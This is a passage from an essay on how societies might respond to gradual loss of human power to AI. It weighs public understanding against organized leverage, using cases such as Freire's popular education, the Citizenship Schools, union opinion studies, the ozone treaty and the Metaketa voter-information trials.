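The political theorist Samuel Bagg offers a version of the power-first view that doesn't depend on this dataset. In *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), he rejects the common view that democracy turns citizens' judgments into policy, so that better judgments would produce better government. He argues that group loyalty strongly shapes voters' opinions, and that people with money and organization can bend almost any method of collecting opinions in their favor, including referendums and citizens' assemblies. He thinks democracy's main purpose is to keep any one group from capturing the state. He considers elections indispensable because they let rivals remove a ruling group even if voters judge badly. To address the inequalities that remain, he favors direct measures, such as redistributing wealth and building unions and other organizations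 that can stand up to dominant groups.

Someone who took this approach to the freight company would strengthen the drivers' union while it could still stop deliveries, limit what the company could spend on politics, and perhaps break the company up, rather than begin by explaining automation to the public. These measures would help even if most people stayed confused about AI, which seems a realistic thing to plan for.

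Bagg is writing about democracy in general, and AI makes his program harder. A union is a counterweight only while its members' work matters. Once it stops mattering, countervailing power would need another source, such as shares in the companies that own the machines or a legal right to veto certain decisions. Dispersing power also requires somebody to notice where it is collecting and who holds it, but a few regulators and organizers may be able to do that.

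### Acting before the leverage is gone

Supporters of the perception-first position can concede nearly all of this. If people lose leverage gradually, those who foresee the loss can use what leverage remains to win protections that would later be out of reach. Duvenaud himself describes a window in which people still have a lot of influence but coordinate badly. He expects AI to make coordination easier while human influence shrinks, and thinks much depends on which happens first. Supporters can therefore argue that a bleaker power-first forecast makes foresight more valuable now.

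An argument that Enns takes from Bhatti and Erikson supports the reply. Low- and middle-income voters are a majority, so politicians can safely ignore them only if those voters don't notice or don't care enough to act. As long as votes can remove a government, what matters is whether voters notice that they are being ignored.

Countries that were already democratic when they found oil stayed democratic, so protections that people build early can survive after those people lose their leverage. But Norwegians did not build their democracy because they foresaw the oil. Norway is therefore evidence that early protections work, but it provides little evidence about whether a warning would lead people to build them.

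Any version of the perception-first reply also requires people to understand what is happening and respond before they lose their leverage. Suppose the freight company's drivers will keep the power to stop deliveries for eight more years, and that organizing, passing a law and defending it in court takes five. They then have three years to understand what is happening. If understanding takes four, the law will be a year late, and a campaign that taught them sooner could get it in place in time. If the response took nine years, no such campaign could save them, and the money would be better spent on speeding up the response. Decades of wide awareness of climate change have brought slow action, which suggests that responding can easily take longer than understanding.

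People must secure protection while they still have leverage, and that protection must last after the leverage is gone. A yearly payment that any later parliament can cancel might not last long once the recipients can no longer threaten anyone. Shares in AI companies might last longer, if the courts still enforced property rights. The people who foresee the loss would therefore have to demand something fairly durable while most of them still had jobs and the harm was mostly a prediction. Power-first proposals have the same deadline, because even a union that understands power well must act before its members become replaceable.

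## The case for building knowledge and organization together

In the earlier timetable, the freight company's drivers spent four years learning and then five years responding, and they finished a year late. Supporters of the third position think people rarely learn in that order. A driver who goes to three meetings about the new dispatch software, argues with a manager about it and loses learns things about the company that a pamphlet wouldn't have taught him. If the drivers did half their learning while they organized, the process would take seven years instead of nine, and they would finish with a year to spare.

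The political scientist Hahrie Han explains why information alone often isn't enough to bring about change. In a 2020 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she describes an early-1990s campaign that taught parents to put babies to sleep on their backs. Sudden infant deaths fell dramatically because parents wanted to protect their babies and could decide how the babies slept. In what Han calls problems of power, the people who want a change lack the authority to make it, or the people with authority don't want it. She thinks citizens become able to act mainly through practice inside organizations. A power-first theorist could agree with this, but Han adds that good organizations also change what their members want and what futures they can imagine.

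### Freire's method

The idea has a long history in *popular education*, meaning adult education in which a disadvantaged group studies its own situation in order to change it. Its best-known theorist is Paulo Freire, a Brazilian who taught poor adults to read in the early 1960s. His method runs roughly as follows:

1. Teachers spend time in a community and collect the words and worries that come up in daily life, such as a debt, a well or a landlord. Freire called these "generative themes".
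2. They turn a theme into a picture or a short story, and a small group discusses it. The teacher mostly asks questions. Who owns the well? Has it always been that way?
3. The group chooses something it can do about the situation and does it.
4. The members meet again, compare what happened with what they expected, and revise their explanation of the problem. Then they go around again.

The Freire Institute's *Concepts Used by Paulo Freire* describes this as a never-ending spiral. Freire goes further in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, arguing that if people give up even part of either reflection or action, "the other immediately suffers". On this view, people who only talk about their situation understand it less well.

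Freire argues for this from the nature of dialogue, but a more ordinary reason is that acting produces information. Suppose the drivers ask the company for the accident records of its automated trucks. If they get the records, they learn how safe the trucks are. If the company refuses and their legislator won't return their calls, they learn something about both. A discussion group that never asked could keep a mistaken theory for years. But people can also learn the wrong lesson from acting. Drivers who lose an early fight may conclude that nothing can be done, or blame the wrong people for the defeat.

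The early evidence is striking but limited. According to a biographical article, *Paulo Freire*, 300 sugarcane harvesters learned to read and write in 45 days in 1962, and the Brazilian government then approved thousands of discussion circles. The military coup of 1964 ended the program, and the new rulers jailed Freire for 70 days. We can't tell from the 45-day figure how well the harvesters read or what they did afterward. The coup supports the case for building power first, since the circles had no way to protect themselves from soldiers.

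### Why an Appalachian valley stayed quiet

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) examines why few people protested in a coal-mining valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where outside companies controlled the land and minerals and most residents were poor. Gaventa drew on Lukes's account of how power can keep grievances from forming. Over generations, the companies kept certain issues and voices out of local politics, until many residents accepted the arrangement and some defended it. On this account, powerlessness helped keep residents from recognizing their grievances. People who lose every conflict may eventually stop seeing it as one, and simply telling them the facts would then do little.

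Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, a conference talk that revisits his book, describes how residents of places dominated by mining companies began to resist. They formed small groups, two of which grew into statewide organizations, one in Tennessee and one in Kentucky, that fought destructive mining and unequal taxation. Both emerged from research in which activists documented who owned the land and mobilized residents around the results. Residents could see that a hillside was ruined, but they needed the records to learn how much land the companies held. The records were of little use until a group was ready to act on them.

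James Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), suggested that Gaventa had overestimated how quiet the residents were. Scott thought that no system of power secures complete consent, and that people often hide their resistance from elites and visiting researchers. He was more puzzled by how often powerless people act as if they could win than by their quiet. If Scott is right, the residents already knew they were being cheated and needed a safe way to discover that their neighbors thought so too, which is a problem of common knowledge. Gaventa calls this one of the most useful criticisms of his book and now thinks researchers should ask both why powerless people stay quiet and why they so often act as if they could win.

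By 2018, mining in the valley had largely disappeared or moved to strip-mining, which employed few people. Poverty had grown, and opioid addiction ran at four to six times the national average. Gaventa also admits that decades of local organizing had failed to reach national politics. Still, residents kept organizing through tax disputes, direct action and community land trusts after their labor had lost most of its value. This is the situation that power-first theorists worry about, and the residents were not helpless in it, although they didn't reverse the region's decline.

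### The Citizenship Schools

The Citizenship Schools of the American civil rights movement are the most famous success of popular education. They began on Johns Island, South Carolina, where most residents were Black. Most Black residents could not vote, partly because the state required a literacy test to register. Esau Jenkins, a farmer and businessman from the island, raised the problem in 1954 at a workshop led by Charleston schoolteacher Septima Clark at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. The SNCC Digital Gateway recounts that he wanted a school to teach his neighbors to read.

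The first class opened in January 1957 in a building owned by a local cooperative. When the organizers later looked for more space, no school, church or other organization on the island dared to rent to them, according to Cooperative Grocer's *The Co-op that Changed the South*. The teacher was Clark's cousin Bernice Robinson. StudySC's *Bernice Robinson* notes that she was a self-employed beautician, so she could do civil rights work without fear of economic reprisal from white people.

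Robinson started by asking her students what they wanted to learn and built her lessons around their answers, while also preparing them for the test. The class met two nights a week for six weeks. By the end, eight of the 14 students had registered to vote, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Remembering Individuals, Remembering Communities*. The Civil Rights Movement Archive says the schools also taught civil rights, organizing, practical politics and tactics of resistance "under the innocuous cover of adult-literacy classes."

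Organizers soon opened classes on neighboring islands, in North Charleston and in Savannah, Georgia. In 1961, as Tennessee's authorities were trying to close Highlander, the program moved to Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which extended it across the South. Searchable Museum's *Citizenship Schools* puts the total at nearly 900 schools between 1957 and 1970. The historian Raymond Gavins gives a similar count and adds that 10,000 people had trained as citizenship tutors by 1966.

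These totals count schools and tutors, so they don't show how many voters the program added. The result from the first class is based on 14 people who chose to attend, with no comparison group. Other groups were registering voters during the same years, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in much of the South, so the schools' contribution is very hard to isolate.

Russell (2010), in *More than Mrs. Robinson*, also disputes the usual story of who taught in the schools. Russell argues that Robinson was more skilled and better educated than historians have assumed, although popular accounts such as *Sea Islands* say that Highlander chose her partly because she had never taught. Russell also argues that she was not typical of the early teachers. On the Sea Islands, the teachers tended to be established leaders such as ministers, and in Savannah they were college students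 already involved in direct action. So the schools probably turned fewer beginners into leaders than their admirers claim. Much of the leadership already existed, as did a cooperative to house the first class, and the schools helped those leaders reach more people.

Russell attributes the schools' failure in the mid to late 1960s to disorganization, mismanagement, conflict between men and women, and quarrels between generations and local groups. She rejects the idea that they faded because the Voting Rights Act had made them unnecessary.

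The literacy test made this case unusually favorable. The registrar required students to be able to read, so the same lessons improved their understanding and gave them a vote. The freight company's drivers can already vote, and they can't gain control over automation by passing an exam. A course would have to help them gain power less directly.

### Consciousness-raising, and what it could not do

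In the late 1960s, American feminists built a movement around small groups of women who studied their own lives. Sarachild's *Consciousness-Raising*, a 1973 talk she later expanded, describes how the practice began in New York Radical Women. The members chose a topic such as childhood, jobs or motherhood, and took turns describing their own experience of it. Then they looked for a pattern and asked who had an interest in keeping things that way. They also read books, but tested them against their own experience. Several had learned this approach as civil rights organizers in the South.

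A woman may think she does all the housework because she is bad at asking for help. If ten other women say the same, she has reason to look for a cause outside herself. Critics on the right and the left told consciousness-raising groups that housework, childcare and sex were petty subjects or matters for therapy. In Lukes's terms, the groups were trying to form grievances that women had learned not to have.

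Sarachild wrote that naming what is really going on is "necessary but insufficient" for change, and that theory and action lead to each other. But she separated the two more than Freire did. She argued that if women feared having to act on whatever they said, they would stop talking honestly about anything they weren't ready to act on. This seems right, and it counts against the strongest form of the third position, because people sometimes think better when nobody expects them to act yet.

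The method is much better at showing that a problem is common than at finding its cause. Drivers who pooled their experiences would quickly learn that the dispatch software had cut everyone's hours, but not who had paid for the commentary praising it. They would need documents for that, as the Appalachian activists did. The founders also assumed that most women were like them, which is risky when a group draws its members from the same circle of friends.

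Jo Freeman, another feminist, thought the movement had a worse problem, which was that many of its groups refused to have leaders or rules. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) argued that every group develops a structure even if it doesn't want one, and that without explicit rules, power goes to whichever friends talk to each other between meetings. These friends need not be conspiring, but nobody elected them, so nobody can remove them, and newcomers can't find out how decisions get made. In practice, influence depended on factors such as a middle-class background, a college education and enough free time to go to all the meetings, so women with full-time jobs usually had little of it.

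Freeman agreed that these groups were very good at getting women to talk about their lives. They floundered at other tasks unless the task was narrow and the members were few, similar in background and in constant contact. The movement's ideas still spread, and people acted on the ones they could apply alone, but not on those that required coordinated political power. A few meetings could help a woman renegotiate the housework but not win public childcare. Only formally organized bodies such as the National Organization for Women could run a national campaign, so they set its priorities, and the discussion groups could only choose whether to take part.

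Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), defended small leaderless groups and called Freeman's article destructive. But Freeman wanted groups to give specific people specific jobs, make them answer to the members, rotate the jobs and share information widely, not to adopt a conventional hierarchy. Her argument seriously qualifies the third position because it shows that people can learn a great deal together without becoming able to act together.

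### Who should run workers' education?

Labor movements have argued about this for more than a century. The Workers' Educational Association, which Albert Mansbridge founded in Britain in 1903, worked with universities, accepted public money and stayed out of party politics. Its critics wanted education that served the labor movement. In 1909, students at Ruskin College in Oxford went on strike, and their supporters set up the Central Labour College, which taught Marxist economics with union funding. They believed a supposedly neutral economics course would teach workers to see the world as their employers did.

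Both models made students depend on whoever funded the teaching. Teachers who rely on universities and public grants may avoid questions that embarrass their funders, but unions can also withdraw funding over what is taught. Brookwood Labor College in New York State trained organizers from 1921 to 1937, and in 1928 the American Federation of Labor told its member unions to withdraw their support because it considered the teaching too radical.

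The same question has come up with AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million academy to train teachers in using AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Teachers may learn a lot there, and the union wants them to have a say in how schools adopt the technology. But an academy funded by companies that sell AI is not well placed to teach them when to refuse it.

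### Do unions change what their members think?

If organizations teach people about their situation, belonging to a union should change how members understand, or at least judge, some issues. Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit tested this in *Informed Preferences?* (2017). They surveyed more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries and used each union's lobbying and public statements to score its position on trade. Members of more protectionist unions heard more from their union about trade and were more protectionist themselves. Nonmembers in the same industries showed no such pattern.

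Kim and Margalit conclude that at most a quarter of the union effect comes from workers joining unions they already agree with. They describe two tests of this in a 2016 summary for the American Journal of Political Science. First, they looked at states that let workers in unionized workplaces decline to pay dues, which makes membership more of a personal choice. If self-selection explained the pattern, the pattern should be stronger in those states, but they found no systematic difference. Second, they looked at the United Auto Workers, which had opposed a trade agreement with Korea for years and then endorsed a revised version. Support for trade restrictions fell among members in the auto industry but not among nonmembers.

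This is good evidence that unions can change members' opinions, but weaker evidence that they improve members' understanding. The members may have learned that the revised agreement protected their jobs, or they may just have followed their leaders. A union that misunderstood AI could pass its mistake on to its members just as effectively.

Larger studies that follow the same people over time are less encouraging. *The Minimal Effects of Union Membership on Political Behavior* (Yan, 2025) combines 14 surveys of 49,638 people from 1956 to 2022 to compare those who joined a union with those who didn't. Joining had no substantive effect on political attitudes or participation, and in many cases Yan could rule out even modest effects. *Turning No Tides* (Hadziabdic), which uses data from Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, finds a small leftward shift in the average new member's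 party preference but none among working-class members. *Cognitive Ability, Union Membership, and Voter Turnout* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2019) argues that earlier research probably overstated how much unions raise turnout, because the abilities that help someone get a well-paid union job also make that person more likely to vote. However, Frymer and Grumbach (2020) found that white workers who joined a union between 2010 and 2016 became less racially resentful.

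The timing of joining complicates all such comparisons. Hadziabdic and Baccaro's *A Switch or a Process?* found, using Swiss and British data, that attitudes start to change well before people join a union. A before-and-after comparison could miss part of that change, but the early change can't be the result of going to union meetings.

The positive and negative findings may be compatible. Kim and Margalit studied an issue that directly affected members' jobs and that their unions talked about constantly, whereas Yan looked at political behavior in general. Members may adopt their union's view on the issues it works hardest to explain and ignore it on the rest. If so, a union could probably inform its members about automation at their own workplace, but only with sustained effort, and a general increase in union membership would do little.

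### Women's savings groups in India

Some of the best modern evidence comes from groups that were not set up for politics. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, the organization Pradan helps village women form self-help groups of 10 to 20 members, who meet regularly to save money and lend it to one another. Pradan's staff worked only in villages they could reach from a field office, usually within about 30 kilometers, so *Strength in Numbers* (Prillaman, 2017) compared 76 villages inside these zones with 76 similar villages just outside.

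In the outside villages, 21% of women had attended a village assembly in the past year. Attendance was about 16 percentage points higher among group members. Members were also about 11 points more likely to have applied to the village council for services, from a base of 9%, and they talked about politics with friends more often. They did not vote more, but nearly all women already voted in village elections.

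Their household incomes didn't clearly improve, so money doesn't explain the change. Prillaman thinks the groups gave women information, confidence and the capacity to act together, but her data can't fully separate the effects of the three. Prillaman (2023) adds in *The Power of Autonomy from the Household and Women's Collective Action* that gender became a more important dividing line in village politics.

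Selection could still explain part of this. In the villages with groups, Prillaman had interviewed only members, who might have been more outgoing to begin with. But 94% of members said they had joined to get access to finance, which counts against that explanation. She also went back to 40% of these villages and sampled women whether or not they belonged to a group. The table gives the resulting estimates, in percentage points.

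| Activity in the past year | Members only, first survey | All women, second survey | Implied effect on members, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended a village assembly | +16 | +7 | +17 |
| Applied to the village council for services | +11 | +4 | +10 |
| Applied to the next level of government | +4 | about 0 | about +1 |
| Attended a campaign event | +6 | −5 | −12 |

The estimates in the middle column are smaller partly because most women in these villages hadn't joined the groups. The last column adjusts for that by assuming the groups had no effect on nonmembers. On that assumption, the results for village politics hold up very well, while the apparent effects on higher government and election campaigns disappear or reverse. The groups seem to have made women more powerful locally, as in Appalachia, but AI policy is mostly made much further away.

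Desai and Joshi (2016), in *Collective Action and Community Development*, guard better against selection bias because they randomly chose which villages in a very poor Indian district would get self-help groups. After two years, women in villages that got the groups were more likely to take part in civic activities. But the groups combined savings with education, so we can't tell from the trial which part mattered.

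Tostan, an organization that began in Senegal, puts more weight on teaching. Its village classes run for about three years and cover human rights, health and literacy, and many participating communities have since publicly declared that they will abandon female genital cutting. Evaluators found that families in these villages reported less cutting than before. But the evaluators did not choose the villages at random. They also relied largely on what women told them about a practice that Senegal made a crime in 1999, so some of the reported decline may have come from women becoming less willing to admit to it.

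None of this yet shows that knowledge and organization achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects, which is the claim that distinguishes the third position. Testing it would require randomly assigning villages or workplaces to receive information, help forming groups, both, or neither. Suppose information alone raised attendance at public meetings by 2 points and groups alone by 7. If the combination raised it by 9, the effects would simply add up, and organizers could do the two in whichever order was cheaper. A rise of 15 would mean that each makes the other work better. Prillaman's wider survey included 76 villages where Pradan had added gender training to the savings groups, which is close to the comparison needed, except that nobody there received the training without a group.

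## Must perception come before every other remedy?

Part of the disagreement among the three positions comes from the word "upstream". People who say that perception is upstream of other remedies could be making any of three claims:

- People perceive a loss before they respond to it (the *timing* claim).
- No remedy can succeed unless people perceive the loss (the *necessity* claim).
- Extra effort does more good if it goes into perception than into anything else (the *priority* claim).

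Only the claim that perception should take priority helps someone with a limited budget decide what to fund, and it doesn't follow from the claims that perception comes first or that it is necessary. A smoke alarm usually sounds before the sprinklers open, but the sprinklers don't need it, because heat opens them. Fuel is necessary for a fire engine to move, but a town whose engine has a full tank and no crew should make hiring a crew the priority.

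The five-step argument for putting perception first is based on the claim that perception is necessary, and its conclusion is that perception should take priority. There is some reason in the argument to think that perception is getting scarcer, but no comparison with power, which could be even scarcer.

### Did anyone need the public to save the ozone layer?

The necessity claim is the easiest to test, because one good counterexample refutes it. A popular candidate is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted these chemicals and led to their phase-out.

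The political scientist Roger Pielke argues in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that governments acted on ozone depletion without much public demand. When pollsters asked Americans about 28 environmental problems in the winter after the Montreal Protocol was signed, ozone depletion came 14th, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. Newspapers had printed very little about it between 1977 and 1985, when officials built much of the policy framework. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that most other governments and peoples had been "unaware or indifferent".

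But coverage from 1977 onward misses an earlier wave of concern. Morrisette's *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* describes CFC spray cans as a major political issue in the United States in the mid-1970s, before the country banned most of them in 1978. American consumers had turned so strongly against the cans that the market collapsed. Benedick also credits public education with building support for research and regulation. When opponents inside the Reagan administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, ridicule from Congress, scientists, the press and the public helped lead Reagan to back strong controls.

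Europeans mostly mobilized after the treaty. Friends of the Earth launched a boycott of CFC aerosols in Britain in 1988, and Parliament then pressed the government to support deeper cuts. Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis covering events up to 1991, concludes that scientific consensus was a necessary condition for the agreement, along with tolerable costs and terms that poorer countries considered fair. Public opinion only sped up the process. Rowlands warns that the sequence of events can't prove causation, but this reading fits the record better than the idea that the public was unaware, since Americans knew and cared early on and most other countries joined without the same public concern.

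### Perception by a few

Somebody did have to notice that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) describes a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who gathered the evidence and took it to governments and manufacturers. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. This changed the situation facing every other government and firm.

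DuPont also had commercial reasons to listen. In 1980 it had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and Pielke argues that the prospect of selling alternatives made it easier for the company to accept regulation. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) notes that scholars often cite the treaty as one of the clearest examples of business influence on environmental negotiations. That influence worked both for and against regulation. European producers wanted to keep selling CFCs, and the American delegation once came across an official European negotiating instruction typed on a French chemical company's letterhead.

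A few informed people may therefore be enough when someone powerful can profit from the remedy. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case because many of those who could stop it would gain from letting it continue. For example, if a law made the freight company rehire its drivers, the company would have no patented substitute to sell.

A society that depends on one small group to notice a danger can also miss the warning because of a programming choice or a budget cut. American and Japanese satellites failed to report the collapse of ozone over Antarctica because programmers had set the computers to reject readings that far below predictions. A British team using balloons found it. In 1985 the British government, which opposed strict controls, stopped funding that team's work, and Benedick thought the motive was obviously political. The American chemical manufacturers' association replaced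 the money because it wanted the question settled either way.

The EU's data protection law raises a similar question closer to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) traces this right back through a 1995 directive to a French law of the late 1970s. Yet most of the people it protected didn't know they had it. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey, only 41% of Europeans had heard of a right to have a say when decisions are automated.

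This shows that a protection can outlast public awareness of it, though perhaps not in full. It doesn't show that lawmakers created the right without public pressure, since the French law followed an outcry over a government plan to link citizens' files. Kayser-Bril (2019) reports in *Automating Society 2019* that the police seem to have felt only loosely bound by that 1978 law, which also required permission before anyone set up a database of people. A parliamentary review in 2011 found that more than a quarter of police databases had no legal authorization, and the state has since legalized them. It may take more informed people to keep a protection than to win it.

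Most people therefore don't need to understand a threat before anyone can stop it. Those in a position to act usually do, although Norway's democracy protected the country from the resource curse without anyone having foreseen the oil. This weaker requirement can't show that collective understanding must come before other remedies, since a few informed officials may be enough to meet it.

### A simple model of where effort helps most

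The priority claim is about amounts, so invented numbers can help. Suppose the strength of a society's response is its reasoning capacity times its coordination capacity times its implementation capacity, each between 0 and 1. Multiplying them means assuming that all three are necessary, since the response is zero if any one of them is zero. "Reasoning" here means the reasoning of whoever needs to act, which could be a few people or millions.

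Early in a decline, people might reason poorly about what is happening to them (0.3), coordinate moderately well (0.5) and still have most of their power to act (0.8). Their response is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. Later, AI has reduced their power to act to 0.1, so their response falls to 0.015 if the other two values stay the same.

| Change | Early response | Late response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.015 |
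| Add 0.1 to reasoning | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Add 0.1 to coordination | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| Add 0.1 to implementation | 0.135 | 0.03 |

An addition of a given size helps most where capacity is lowest. Early on, the best place to add 0.1 is reasoning, but late in the decline it is implementation, where the same addition doubles the response. If implementation fell by 0.05 a year, it would drop below reasoning after ten years and become the better place to add. Theorists who put perception first and those who put power first could then each be right about different decades.

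This comparison assumes that people respond soon after the investment. If instead they invest early, the improvement lasts, and the decisive fight comes late, early spending on reasoning yields a response of 0.02 at the time of the fight, and early spending on implementation yields 0.03. Someone who expects that fight to come late should start securing votes, ownership and legal rights now, even though understanding is the scarcer factor today. Putting perception first makes most sense if the important decisions will come soon.

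### Unequal costs, feedback and thresholds

The table also assumes that a 0.1 increase in anything costs the same. Early on, reasoning is the better investment unless raising it costs more than about 2.7 times as much as raising implementation. Late in the decline, implementation is the better investment unless raising it costs more than three times as much as raising reasoning. If Hadshar is right that tools for understanding are cheap because building them requires no legislation, perception could come first even fairly late. But these tools improve reasoning only if people use them, and nobody has reliable estimates of any of these costs.

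Changes in one factor can also raise another. Hadshar thinks that power grabs, economic change and people's ability to make sense of events interact in complex ways, according to her interviewer's summary in an 80,000 Hours interview. The next table assumes that adding 0.1 to one factor also adds 0.05 to another, with only one such effect in each row.

| Feedback | Early response | Late response | Position it favors |
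|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding helps people win power (reasoning raises implementation) | 0.17 | 0.03 | Perception first |
| Organizing teaches people (coordination raises reasoning) | 0.168 | 0.021 | Both together, but only early |
| Power gets people information (implementation raises reasoning) | 0.158 | 0.035 | Power first, mainly late |

If understanding helps people win power, spending on reasoning is clearly best early and ties with spending on implementation late. If organizing teaches people, it narrowly beats a pure information campaign early but later achieves less than restoring some power would. If power gets people information, as when a union can force a company to release accident records, implementation is almost as good as reasoning even at the start. All three effects probably exist, so the practical disagreement is about which is largest.

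Multiplying reasoning by coordination also slightly strengthens the case for building knowledge and organization together. Early on, adding 0.1 to both raises the response by 0.072, compared with 0.064 for the two separate gains combined. But the multiplication is an assumption of the model, so this difference can't count as evidence for the position.

A response may also need to reach a certain size before it achieves anything, just as a bill needs enough votes to pass. If the threshold is 0.15, the early addition to reasoning is the only single addition in the first table that reaches it, which favors putting perception first. If the threshold is 0.13, any of the three early additions would be enough, and people should choose the one that takes the fewest resources. Late in the decline, even perfect reasoning and coordination would produce a response of only 0.1, so people could not reach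 either threshold without more power.

The decline can also pass a threshold after which people can't recover by themselves. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) tracks which groups can settle a decision when their members agree. In the worst case, one such group decides everything. The paper recommends watching how the human share of these groups changes and checking whether organizations could still restore human decision-making if they had to. This fits the third position best, because it combines noticing the loss with keeping the means to reverse it. *Disempowerment spirals* similarly recommends noticing and containing problems while they are small, but also strengthening humanity's general ability to respond.

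Thresholds also change what kind of perception is useful. Chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, with no evident effect on the ozone layer before the springtime collapses began. Watching only for visible damage would have given no warning, but Molina and Rowland had raised the alarm years earlier because they understood the chemistry. If human influence can collapse in the same way, a few people who understand the mechanism early may be more useful than millions who notice the harm once it is obvious.

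Testing whether perception must come first would require studying failures as well as successes. The ozone treaty can show that mass understanding isn't always necessary, but not how often proposals fail for lack of it. Researchers could collect a large number of proposed protections against slow harms and record how many people understood each harm, how well supporters had organized and what leverage they had before lawmakers decided. If most of the failed campaigns had plenty of leverage that hardly anyone thought to use, perception was the scarce factor. If most had well-informed supporters whom lawmakers could safely ignore, power was. Researchers would still need to find out what resources it takes to raise each factor by a given amount.

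## What voters do when told how politicians perform

If people mainly lack an accurate picture of those in power, giving them credible facts should change what they do. Elections are a convenient place to test this because researchers can inform randomly chosen voters and compare their votes with everyone else's. These trials can separate informed citizens from uninformed ones, which Gilens and Page could not do.

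The trials are based on the theory that voters should become more likely to support a politician when they learn he has done better than they thought, and less likely when they learn he has done worse. Donors have spent a lot of money on this idea. The National Democratic Institute, an American organization, has invested in more than 15,000 civil society groups worldwide, partly to increase people's political knowledge.

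### Six trials with one plan

Early trials disagreed about whether telling voters how politicians perform works, and journals publish studies that find an effect more often than studies that find none. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the most serious attempt to address both problems. For this project, called Metaketa I, the research network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP) organized seven teams to run closely matched trials in six countries. Before collecting any results, the teams jointly registered their hypotheses, measures and statistical tests, and promised to publish whatever they found. The Indian trial fell through, leaving two trials in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico.

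In the part common to all the trials, voters privately received facts about a politician or party by flyer, text message or video within two months of an election. In Benin the facts were about legislators' work in the National Assembly, and in Burkina Faso they were about the quality of local public services. Voters in Brazil, Mexico and one of the Ugandan trials learned about irregularities in local spending, while the other Ugandan trial covered candidates' experience and policy positions. The material compared each politician with others in the region or country so voters could tell whether a figure was high or low.

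The same fact can be good news to one voter and bad news to another. Suppose a legislator takes part in debates a little more than most of his colleagues. This is good news to a voter who thought the legislator hardly spoke, and bad news to one who thought he was among the most active. Most of the teams therefore asked people beforehand what they believed, and the analysis separates voters who got good news from those who got bad news. Voters' prior beliefs were almost uncorrelated with politicians' actual performance (the correlation was 0.05), so they had plenty to learn.

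The table combines results from the six trials. The turnout estimates adjust for differences between voters and come from *Meta-Analysis* (Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues, 2019), a chapter of the project's book.

| Outcome | News | Predicted change | Estimated change (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the incumbent | Good | Up | +0.6 | −2.0 to +3.2 |
| Vote for the incumbent | Bad | Down | +0.4 | −2.8 to +3.5 |
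| Turnout | Good | Up | +0.2 | about −2.3 to +2.7 |
| Turnout | Bad | Down | +1.8 | about −0.6 to +4.2 |

None of these estimates differs reliably from zero, and both of the bad-news estimates are in the opposite direction from what was expected. The researchers also reran the analysis 18,886 ways, for example by leaving out one country or defining good news differently. Fewer than 1% of these analyses showed a significant effect on vote choice. About 10% showed that bad news raised turnout, and there were hints that a few people who would otherwise have stayed home voted for the opposition.

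The pooled data would probably have revealed a change in five votes in a hundred, but could easily have missed a change in two, which is enough to decide a close race. So Metaketa I rules out large average effects of this kind of campaign but not small ones.

The Indian team had to stop its trial because of a local political backlash. If politicians resisted because they expected the information to cost them votes, this might have been the one trial where the information would have changed how people voted. However, Dunning and colleagues calculated that good news in India would have had to move votes by at least 17 percentage points to make the combined result significant, far more than in any of the other trials.

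### Where the chain broke

For information to change a vote, it has to reach the voter, make sense to her, change her opinion of the politician and outweigh her other reasons. The Metaketa teams tried to find out which of these steps had failed. People learned some of what the campaigns told them, though less in some countries than in others. But the information had no detectable effect on how honest or hardworking they thought the politician was, and Dunning and colleagues consider this the most plausible reason that votes didn't change.

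Several popular explanations for the failure found little support. Voters who trusted the source responded no more than those who didn't. Sharing an ethnic group or party with the politician made no clear difference, and neither did the closeness of the race. Some politicians seem to have tried to undermine bad news about themselves, but the campaigns also failed where no politician tried this.

These results are awkward for both main positions. The trials can't show that informed people are powerless, because the voters had a vote that counted and didn't change their minds. Supporters of putting perception first can fairly reply that the campaigns never improved perception, so nobody has tested what better perception would have done. But that reply weakens Hadshar's argument that epistemic interventions are unusually tractable. People with local expertise designed these campaigns, which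 used flyers, texts and short videos, as cheap epistemic interventions usually do.

There is also some doubt about the measurements, because the pooled analysis relied on voters' own reports of how they had voted. In Mexico, the method for keeping votes secret in the survey confused many people, and the official returns differed from the reports. According to EGAP's *The Effect of Incumbent Malfeasance Revelations*, leaflets about the misuse of public money raised the incumbent party's share of the vote by 3 points. Mexicans already had low expectations of their mayors, and EGAP reports that the party gained where the audits led people to think better of it. This may happen when an audit finds less misuse than voters had assumed.

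### Audits on the radio

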